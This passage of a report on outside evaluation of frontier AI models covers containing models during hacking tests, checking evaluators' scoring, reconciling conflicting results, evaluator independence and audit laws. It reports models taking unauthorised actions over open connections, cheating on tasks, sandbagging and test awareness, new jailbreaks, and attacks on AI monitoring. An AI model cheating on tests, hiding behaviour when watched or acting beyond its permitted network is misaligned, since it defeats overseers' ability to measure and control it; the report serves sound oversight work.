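| Keep transcripts and network logs | Evaluator | Developer keeps its own record of when the model was in use |
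| Warn affected outsiders and other clients | Evaluator | Developer takes over if the evaluator can't reach them |
| Approve a restart after an incident | Developer | Evaluator repeats all the earlier checks |

Both sides may write parts of the prompt, so somebody has to read the whole text as the model will receive it and compare every statement about the network with the results of the connection test. This check might take an hour, and it would have exposed the contradiction at Irregular.

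An evaluator with secret test questions may not want the developer to read its prompts or transcripts. It can still share the connection results, the list of permitted addresses and any alerts. The two sides can name a third party to inspect the prompts and transcripts, or the evaluator can let one of the developer's security staff read them without keeping a copy.

For the restart, the agencies recommend confirming that monitors, logs, lists of permitted addresses and shutdown controls all work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk. The agencies suggest placing canaries in the environment, which are markers that reveal when a model has reached something outside its limits. A canary on a machine just beyond the permitted network would give early warning even if the main monitor failed.

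The guidance is voluntary and covers more than hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and messages to outside people. An evaluator testing whether a model can run a business should therefore use fake payment accounts and a closed email system.

### Realism against containment

Internet access can make a hacking test more informative, because real attackers go online to look up documentation, download tools and gather information about their targets. Irregular argues that a threat scenario is less realistic without controlled access, so a developer might underestimate what criminals could do with the model. AISI opened its connection for similar reasons.

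The main stated purpose of internet access, though, was to let the models download tools, which doesn't require the whole internet. An evaluator can copy the most useful software and documentation into the sandbox beforehand. If the model needs something else, a monitored gateway can allow connections to a short list of approved sites. The gateway should permit only downloads, because a site that also accepts messages or uploads gives the model a way to reach people.

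A closed environment's copies of online material may be incomplete, so a model may fail because a file is missing rather than because it lacks the skill. The evaluator can measure this by giving skilled people the same environment and recording what they ask for. If they can solve the tasks, lack of internet access probably isn't why the model failed. The developer can also allow for some underestimation when it compares the score with a threshold.

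Some tests may still need the live internet. For unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Doing fewer runs is not a good substitute, because nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs at AISI included unauthorised actions. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such run.

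The comparison with Irregular shows that a past record can be an unreliable guide to safety. Anthropic found problems in about one of every 23,500 runs in its first search, while AISI found them in about one of every 12. The figures come from different models and tasks, and many of Anthropic's runs probably never had an open connection. Still, an evaluator that had seen thousands of runs without a problem could have concluded that open access was safe, then had an incident within days of giving a newer model a harder task.

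A sealed test should therefore be the default, even if it estimates the model's abilities less precisely. The developer can correct for a low score by adding protections or running another test. The companies whose systems the models attacked had not agreed to take part, and most had no way to prepare. If a question that could change the release decision requires the live internet, the evaluator should prove, before starting the test, that it can stop the model.

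## Checking and combining the results

An outside team's score can be wrong because of carelessness, unclear scoring rules or a faulty test. A correct score can also differ from the developer's own. Staff have to work out which of these has happened before anyone uses the score in a release decision.

### Checks on contractors' work

Staff can mix transcripts whose correct scores they already know into a contractor's ordinary workload. If they plant 20 transcripts with real violations and the contractor flags 17, the detection rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. Staff should also plant harmless transcripts that look suspicious, because a contractor who flagged everything would catch all 20 violations.

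Planted cases are most useful when contractors report nothing. If they read 1,000 transcripts and find no real violations, their results on the planted cases show whether they would have noticed one. Past incidents make good planted cases, but staff have to replace them regularly because people who work on several releases will start to recognise them. To test red teamers, staff can leave a known weakness in the test copy of the model and see whether anyone reports it.

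Reading transcripts won't reveal every fault in a test, so staff should also rerun a sample of the contractor's tests. The Frontier Model Forum says reruns often expose errors in the original set-up, biased scoring, and results that depend on small details of the prompt. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, can also change a score.

Some difference between the two runs is normal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If staff rerun 30 such tasks once each, only about ten results can change. If the model has a 50% chance of solving each of those ten, the contractor's total and the staff's will differ by five or more only about 4% of the time,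 so a gap that large deserves investigation. So does any task that the model solves every time for the contractor and never for the staff.

METR runs each of its own tasks six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs per model. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs that may involve cheating, and several human reviewers check the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. A manager who allows time only for the runs will have none left for these checks.

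### An example with 200 transcripts

Scoring some transcripts twice shows how consistently people apply the rules. Suppose staff and contractors separately read the same 200 transcripts and flag those that break the developer's policy:

| | Contractors flag | Contractors don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff flag | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Staff don't flag | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

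They agree on 170 of the 200, or 85%. But staff flag 20% of transcripts and contractors 25%, so they would often agree by chance:

0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65

Cohen's kappa, also used in the trial task for candidates, is therefore (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. With 200 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.43 to 0.71.

Most of the raw agreement comes from the 140 transcripts that neither side flagged. The two sides agreed on only half of the 60 that at least one of them flagged. The problem gets worse when violations are rare. If each side flagged four of the 200 transcripts, with two in common, raw agreement would be 98%, enough to meet a contract requirement of 95%, but kappa would be only 0.49.

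The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many violations both groups missed. Contractors flagged three-quarters of the transcripts that staff flagged. If they also caught three-quarters of all violations, their 50 flags imply a total of about 67, seven more than the two groups found together. Wrong flags would make this estimate too high. Violations that are hard for both groups to spot would make it too low.

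### Finding the cause of the disagreement

Staff can sort the 30 disputed transcripts by rule and by scorer to find out whether the disagreements come from the rules or the scorers. Suppose that in 16 of the 20 transcripts that only contractors flagged, the model tried to open a forbidden file and failed. Contractors counted failed attempts as violations, staff did not, and the written policy doesn't mention them. Giving the scorers more training won't help until somebody decides whether failed attempts count.

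If failed attempts count, staff should have flagged 56 transcripts instead of 40, and correcting their labels raises agreement to 93% and kappa to 0.82. If failed attempts don't count, contractors should have flagged 34 instead of 50, and correcting their labels raises agreement to 93% and kappa to 0.77. Either decision removes more than half of the disagreement, but the violation rate based on staff labels is 28% if failed attempts count and 20% if they don't. The wording of the rule affects the reported result more than the contractors' remaining mistakes do.

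Suppose instead that the disputes involve many rules, but 18 of the 30 come from one of five contractors, who read a fifth of the transcripts. That contractor's scoring is probably the problem, so staff should rescore all of that contractor's work, not just the sample.

When the pattern is less clear, two staff members can score the same 50 transcripts separately. If they disagree with each other about as often as with the contractors, the rules are probably too vague. If they agree with each other, the contractors may need more training, or the staff may share a habit that isn't in the written rules. Asking everyone to write a one-line reason for each score helps distinguish these explanations.

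Someone who did not score the transcripts should settle the disputed ones. The team should then try the revised rules on new transcripts, because everyone will remember the discussion of the old ones. The same checks work when the scorer is an AI model.

### Why two careful teams can get different results

Two teams can disagree without either making a mistake, because they may be testing different claims. In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness and budget a capable user might have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic adversary has the resources to carry out.

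One of OpenAI's three main examples is the AISI hacking test in which a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%. In the test, models attacked simulated networks, called cyber ranges, one step at a time. AISI charts the average number of steps completed, and on that scale a 59% gain would turn ten steps into about 16. OpenAI says the score should count as a lower bound when performance is still rising at the largest budget.

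AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on its shorter hacking tasks. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit makes models easier to compare but understates what each can do. A developer that used those scores to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold could reach the wrong conclusion even though the data are sound.

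Cheating can instead inflate a score. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of tasks it can handle, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

There is no perfect way to score a run in which the model cheats. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks had no data left. Counting cheating as failure is too harsh if the model could have solved the task honestly. If there is time, repairing the flaw and rerunning the task would show whether it could.

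The third example is Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5. The model had a reason to score below 50% but scored 99.6%, according to OpenAI's system card. It seemed to suspect a test in 52% of the samples from that condition, compared with 22.1% of Apollo's samples overall.

Nobody gets 99.6% by luck, so the result is still evidence of what GPT-5.5 can do, but test awareness makes it weaker evidence of how the model tends to behave.

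OpenAI's guidance also covers refusals, questions the model has seen before and faulty tasks. OpenAI's own tests have included faulty tasks. The GPT-5.5 card used a set of 20 real engineering problems as one of four tests of whether a model could speed up AI research, and the best score among the models it compared was 5.8%. For the next release, OpenAI replaced the test after finding that some of the problems could not be solved under test conditions. The low scores may therefore have understated the models' abilities.

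### Resolving a conflict

When an outside result conflicts with an in-house one, the two teams should compare their set-ups before they argue about conclusions:

1. **Model version.** AISI tested a newer snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview and saw it complete a cyber range that no model had completed before. SecureBio's snapshots of GPT-5.5 also differed slightly from the released model.
2. **Harness.** GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent.
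3. **Budget.** The teams should compare tokens, time and the number of attempts. Cost per success is also useful, because an attacker may be able to afford many failures.
4. **Scoring.** On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with one attempt per task and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. The teams should also check how each counted refusals and cheating.

They should then check whether chance could explain the gap. For GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the GPT-5.5 card reports 1 success in 10 attempts, the GPT-5.6 card reports 2 in 10, and AISI's article reports 3 in 10. None of these documents explains the difference, but a model that succeeds a fifth of the time could easily produce all three results.

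The choice of GPT-5.5 figure affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. If the models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as the one observed would occur about 2% of the time with the lowest GPT-5.5 figure, 7% with the middle one and 18% with the highest (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Sol is probably better, but ten attempts are too few to show by how much.

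If a gap remains, the teams can rerun the test and change one thing at a time. Suppose staff score a model at 45% on a hacking test with a threshold of 50%, and an outside firm scores it at 62%. The firm used a different harness and ten times the budget. Running the two missing combinations gives this picture:

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's harness | 45% | 49% |
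| Firm's harness | 54% | 62% |

The harness accounts for more of the gap than the budget does, and the model scores above the threshold with the firm's harness even at the smaller budget. If the firm's transcripts show no cheating, the developer should use the 62% score, because the threshold is about what the model can do and an attacker could build a good harness too. Averaging the original scores would give 53.5%, which isn't the result of any set-up that was tested.

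One confirmed jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, no matter how many other attempts failed. Teams can pool their measured rates of bad behaviour only if they used the same tasks and definitions.

For disputes that remain after the rerun, the developer should record each side's view, the evidence for it, what would settle the question and whether the answer could change the release decision. OpenAI did part of this for gpt-oss when it published its reasons for rejecting recommendations. The record should also have room for an evaluator's decision that it can't reach a conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, for example, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a model for which Apollo declined to give any formal assessment.

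### Inside and outside findings on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts findings from five outside organisations next to the company's own. It covers three models, but most of the outside work concerned Sol, the most capable.

| Subject | OpenAI's own finding | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | High capability, like GPT-5.5 | SecureBio: could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience |
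| Hacking | High, but no working exploit of critical severity | Irregular: equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger; AISI: stronger |
| AI research | Below High | METR: could not fully automate AI research |
| Scheming and sabotage | More likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users asked, though rarely | Apollo: no evidence of substantially higher risk; AISI: no confirmed sabotage unless earlier steps already contained it |
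| Safeguards | The best automated attack fell from 10% success to 0% after fixes | AISI: new universal jailbreaks in every round |

Irregular and AISI described Sol's hacking skills differently, but their numbers are compatible. On Irregular's newest test, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, nearly twice the success rate of GPT-5.5, which solved 11 of 205. Both rates were low, which may be why Irregular called the improvement slight. Both evaluators' results were consistent with OpenAI's decision to place Sol below its Critical level.

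METR's conclusion offers only limited support for OpenAI's classification of Sol. OpenAI rated Sol below High for AI self-improvement, and the GPT-5.5 card had defined High as roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. METR ruled out full automation of AI research and the Critical level, which is above High. A model could fall short of both thresholds and still be as good as that engineer, so the finding that Sol was below High rested on OpenAI's own evaluations. Sol's card leaves out METR's three time estimates, though it explains why METR didn't trust the measurement and links to the full report.

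The evaluators' findings on cheating seem to conflict. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On AISI's hacking tasks, Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. The tasks and harnesses differed, and METR notes that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR may also not have included GPT-5.5 in its comparison, since its public list in May gave no time horizon for that model. Running both models on both sets of tasks would resolve most of the apparent conflict.

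Another disagreement would be harder to settle. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. Apollo found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 snapshot. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* suggested Apollo's finding might complicate METR's. Sol may suspect tests less often, or it may write down its suspicions less often. More tests that rely on its written reasoning can't distinguish these possibilities, but methods that read its internal activity might.

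Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. The GPT-5.5 card had given 22.1% rather than 43%, and the snapshot, the mix of tests or the grading may have changed since. It is safer to compare models within one card than across two.

### Whether outside findings affected the release

Outside findings most clearly affected the safeguards. Four private red-teaming organisations began work on June 3, 2026, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. They and AISI could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and how the filters classified each request. AISI often needed only hours to develop a new jailbreak, and some of its jailbreaks worked on long hacking tasks.

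OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The 0% in OpenAI's own results is for one known attack, measured after OpenAI had adapted its defences to it, so the two results are compatible. AISI's finding is better evidence of what a skilled new attacker could do. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether AISI retested the final version. For GPT-5.5, AISI had been unable to check the final fix because OpenAI gave it a version with a configuration error.

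OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on June 26, when it gave a small group of partners access to the models at the US government's request. It published the full card on July 9, when it released the models to everyone. Unlike the preview's summary, the full card's opening summary says that OpenAI was taking a more conservative approach, with cyber safeguards on Sol that blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI may have tightened the filters because of AISI's jailbreaks, but the card mentions only continuing work against attackers who adapt.

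The card says that an internal report on safeguards informed the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the company's decision to release the models. The public version of that report includes the findings from AISI and the private testers, so the group probably saw them and judged the remaining risk acceptable. Whether the outside capability tests made any difference is less clear, because their results were broadly consistent with classifications that OpenAI had also reached through its own tests, and the card doesn't identify any classification that an outside result changed.

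## When hired help counts as independent assurance

A developer that uses outside evaluators can claim that outsiders helped with its safety tests, or that outsiders checked them. The second claim is much stronger, and it is justified only if someone outside the company could have concluded that the tests or the release decision was wrong and told the public.

A system card can easily blur the difference between hired help and independent assurance. For Mythos 5.1, for example, outside experts supplied an exercise and ratings but did not check the conclusion Anthropic drew from that work. The gpt-oss review came closer to a check, because the reviewers examined OpenAI's methods and METR published an account of its recommendations.

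### Five questions about the evaluator

**Who chose the methods?** A contractor who runs the developer's own test suite may catch mistakes in how staff ran it, but will repeat any fault in its design. Outsiders who bring their own tests can expose those faults. The Frontier Model Forum also counts work by a developer's own employees as open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original tests. These employees may well find problems their colleagues missed, but the company still pays them and decides what they can publish.

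**Who controls publication?** The public should be able to find out about a bad result even if the developer dislikes it. An evaluator meets this standard if it can publish its conclusions and mark any redactions, but not if the developer must approve the whole text, even if the developer has never refused.

An evaluator's independence depends less on the size of a developer's fee than on the share of the evaluator's income it represents. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed company or similar audit client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees two years running. Even an evaluator that earned all its income in equal parts from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get almost 17% from each, which is above that threshold.

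An evaluator has more to lose from a harsh report if it has to ask the developer for access before every release than if its contract covers the next three releases.

An evaluator that builds a test and later vouches for the results is partly reviewing its own work. SecureBio helped create the virology test that Anthropic uses, so another organisation should judge whether the test is a sound basis for a threshold. Advice can cause a milder version of the same problem. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of the automated research section in two successive Anthropic risk reports, from February and August 2026. If Anthropic adopted any of METR's suggestions after the first review, METR was partly judging its own ideas in the second.

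The answers for four common kinds of evaluator are roughly these:

| | Contractor running the developer's suite | Paid specialist firm | Unpaid non-profit | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the methods | Developer | Firm, within an agreed scope | Non-profit, within an agreed scope | Institute |
| Controls publication | Developer | Developer usually reviews the text | Developer can usually remove secrets | Institute, though it may keep results private |
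| Pays | Developer | Developer | Donors, sometimes with free model use from the developer | Taxpayers |
| Can withdraw access | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, where testing is voluntary |
| Reviews its own work | If it also vouches for the results | If it built the developer's tests | If it has advised the developer | If it suggested the safeguards it is testing |

A contractor's work supports only the claim that outsiders helped with testing. It could count as independent assurance if the contractor reran tests that staff had already run and was free to publish any differences in the results, but few contractors have the right to publish.

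A paid specialist firm can do independent testing in the Forum's sense. Gray Swan, for example, used its own software and tasks to attack Fable 5.1. A developer can fairly call this testing independent in method, but should disclose the fee next to the result.

An unpaid non-profit is more financially independent of the developer than a paid evaluator, but its evidence may still come mostly from the developer. In its work on Mythos 5.1, METR could choose what to ask Anthropic and how to interpret the answers, but it could have missed a problem that Anthropic had also missed or left out.

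A government institute's access can depend on the developer, even though the institute looks the most independent of the four. Anthropic reportedly left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI models and want their countries' companies to succeed.

No evaluator in the table is independent on every question, so readers learn little from the word "independent" unless the developer also answers the five questions. The answers would take about half a page of a system card.

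### How pressure changes the value of a report

Dependence on a developer mostly pushes an evaluator towards reassurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and an evaluator would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the evaluator reports everything it finds and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw to about 5%:

(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05

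Now suppose the evaluator stays quiet about half the flaws it finds. It would then give a clean report on 60% of flawed models, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report would be about 13%:

(0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

The clean report is still some evidence of safety, but the remaining risk is more than twice as high. A critical report is no less convincing, and arguably more so, when the evaluator had a reason to keep quiet. METR's dependence is therefore little reason to doubt its finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, but somewhat more reason to doubt its reassuring findings about the same model.

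It is much harder to estimate how strong the pressure is in practice. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on companies' "good side". At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR likewise described "soft pressure" on auditors to keep good relationships so that companies would want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The clearest evidence that such pressure affects a published text is the Hugging Face investigators' footnote about their own drafting.

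Criticizing a developer evidently doesn't always end an evaluator's access. METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring exposed several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic still gave METR access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. However, the public record can't show what evaluators decided to leave out, or which ones were never invited because they seemed likely to be difficult.

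More money would not solve this problem. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it hardly needs fees from developers. But it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as surviving "on whatever access they can negotiate".

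Free access to a company's models may also bias an investigation. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face investigators used their free credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If that model tended to assess related models too leniently, the investigators' findings could have been biased too. Rechecking a sample of the results with another company's model would be a sensible precaution.

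The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessment complements internal safety work rather than replaces it, because in-house teams know their systems and development processes best. Its members are developers with an interest in keeping the work in-house, but the argument is reasonable. A commenter on a 2024 blog post about outside evaluators recalled an employee of one AI company saying that the evaluators were slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities.

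This is compatible with Chan's concern, which is about who can report a result freely, not who can measure a model most accurately, as the Forum's argument is. In-house staff may be the best people to run a difficult test and still be the wrong people to vouch for the result. The disagreement is over whether developers should keep the power to choose who checks their models, and the Forum's technical report lets them keep it.

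### What happened when pollution auditors stopped depending on their clients

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a good experiment on how pay affects pollution auditors, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers have not run such an experiment on AI evaluators. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers choose and pay their outside evaluators.

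The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

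Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

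The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the way clients hire and pay auditors can corrupt their reports, but it would be a mistake to apply the 80% figure to AI. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Gujarat's auditors were also doing cheap, routine work for clients who often wanted only a certificate. Evaluators such as METR publish their reasoning and have a reputation to protect, so they probably distort their findings much less to begin with.

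Some of the reforms would also be hard to copy. An engineer can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two careful teams can disagree about a model's abilities. Random assignment requires a large pool of interchangeable auditors, but AI developers rely on a handful of organisations with different specialities. A random draw could assign a biosecurity group to test hacking skills, which would be useless.

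Repeat measurements are easier to adopt. A developer could pay a second evaluator to rerun a random sample of the first evaluator's tests, and tell both evaluators in advance. It could also pay the fees for several releases into a fund that someone else controls, and let that person choose among two or three qualified evaluators each time. The evaluator would then have less reason to fear losing the next job over a harsh report.

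California may go further. In November 2026, according to CalMatters, an expert panel convened by the governor recommended that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them. The panel also recommended that the state license auditors and be able to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. These are only recommendations so far, and they would not solve the shortage of qualified evaluators.

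### From rare tests to company-wide reviews

Two years earlier, the main complaint was that companies hardly used outside evaluators. In 2024, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* tried to correct a common belief that METR had regular access to models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. The post found only one recent case of pre-release sharing, between Google DeepMind and the UK institute. That access was minimal because DeepMind kept the safety training on and did not allow fine-tuning.

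Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. According to the post, deep access might be hard to provide, but there was no reason API access should be. The post also said that red teaming should not be counted as evaluation. Red teamers typically spent about ten hours each exploring a model, while an evaluation organisation might use a test suite that had taken 10,000 hours to develop.

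Most of that has changed. Between March and November 2026, METR published two summaries of pre-release evaluations, four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and the results of its attacks on monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators now often get reasoning traces and model versions with fewer safeguards. But access is still voluntary. There has also been little visible progress on the post's most ambitious idea, that a company could bind itself not to release a model until it passed an outside test. The post predicted that this would happen only through regulation.

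METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was an attempt at a different kind of outside check. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at its release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

METR negotiated an agreement with each company. According to METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR ran four of its own benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and gave the models eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. The companies also reported incidents to METR privately and described their monitoring. The attack on Anthropic's monitoring was part of the same project. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised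 METR, says METR then prepared a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on the industry.

This arrangement has some advantages over a pre-release test. METR chose the methods, and no product launch depended on when it finished. Because four companies were involved, any one that refused would have drawn attention, which probably made refusing a little harder.

It also had limits. Companies joined voluntarily, and METR had to rely partly on their statements, for instance that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The company reports are private, so outside readers get less information about a single developer than that developer did. METR considers periodic reviews much more promising than release-by-release assessments for detecting misaligned models, and it is surely right about models that companies use internally for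 months before release.

In a proposal published on July 28, 2026, the day before its first visit to OpenAI, METR also argued that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need: they should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, they could ask for experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

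METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was one of these narrower investigations. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised its authors but argued that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted outside investigators to have the sort of access that American transport accident investigators have, with the law requiring it if companies won't offer it.

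### What laws and codes require

As of early December 2026, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring independent tests of models. American state laws mostly require developers to describe their use of third parties, and in the one state that requires a regular audit, the audit covers something other than the models.

| Rule | Date | Outside check | Main limitation |
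|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use since 2025 | Model evaluations, with two exceptions | Applies only to developers that sign |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | Developers describe their own practice |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | None required | Developers describe their own practice |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Audits from January 2028 | Annual audit | Covers compliance with the Act |
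| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | Voluntary audits | Regulate auditors without requiring audits |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Companies pledge to use outside auditors | Not binding |

The EU Code's rule on outside evaluation has an exception for a model that is as safe as a comparable one. This exception weakens the rule because it depends partly on the developer's own judgement of its model. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

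California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes this requirement, and the one in New York's similar law, as a commitment the developer defines for itself (*Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). A developer could apparently comply by describing very modest plans.

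Both states had considered requiring independent audits. California legislators dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to address opposition to SB 53, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that generates evidence for later policy, but says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

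Illinois kept its audit requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every year, these developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with the Act and their internal controls. They must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for companies of this size.

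The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the text the Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the results. It entitles auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read it on site and restrict their notes. These rules secure access better than any voluntary agreement so far, because a developer that denies its auditor access breaks the law.

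But an auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework perfectly without learning whether the framework was any good. The developer also still chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so officials may be unable to tell whether the developer removed something important. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) also objects that the law calls for a profession that does not yet exist, though developers and auditors have until 2028 to establish one.

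California has taken the opposite approach by regulating auditors first. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. Legislators softened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version of the bill barred this for 12 months after an audit, while the final version bars auditors from seeking or accepting such jobs only during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

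These rules apply to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Ordinary pre-release testing of a model seems to fall outside them, so a firm could still build a developer's test suite and then vouch for the results. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit when someone sues over harm caused by a model, though the audit doesn't decide the case. That gives developers a reason to buy audits voluntarily, and perhaps to look for lenient auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sped up the work on both laws, and the registry of auditors is now due in 2027.

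Federal measures are still voluntary. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House accord. An executive order in June called for the framework, under which the government can get access to a leading model up to 30 days before its release. Companies may face more pressure than "voluntary" suggests, since OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The accord asks each company for outside audits and for a board committee to oversee internal and external reports, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

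Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but none had become law by late November. One bipartisan bill would require security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). The Washington Examiner article supports a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would have licensed verifiers monitor developers continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. An Illinois auditor who reached the same conclusion in 2028 could include it in a report, which the developer would then redact and publish.
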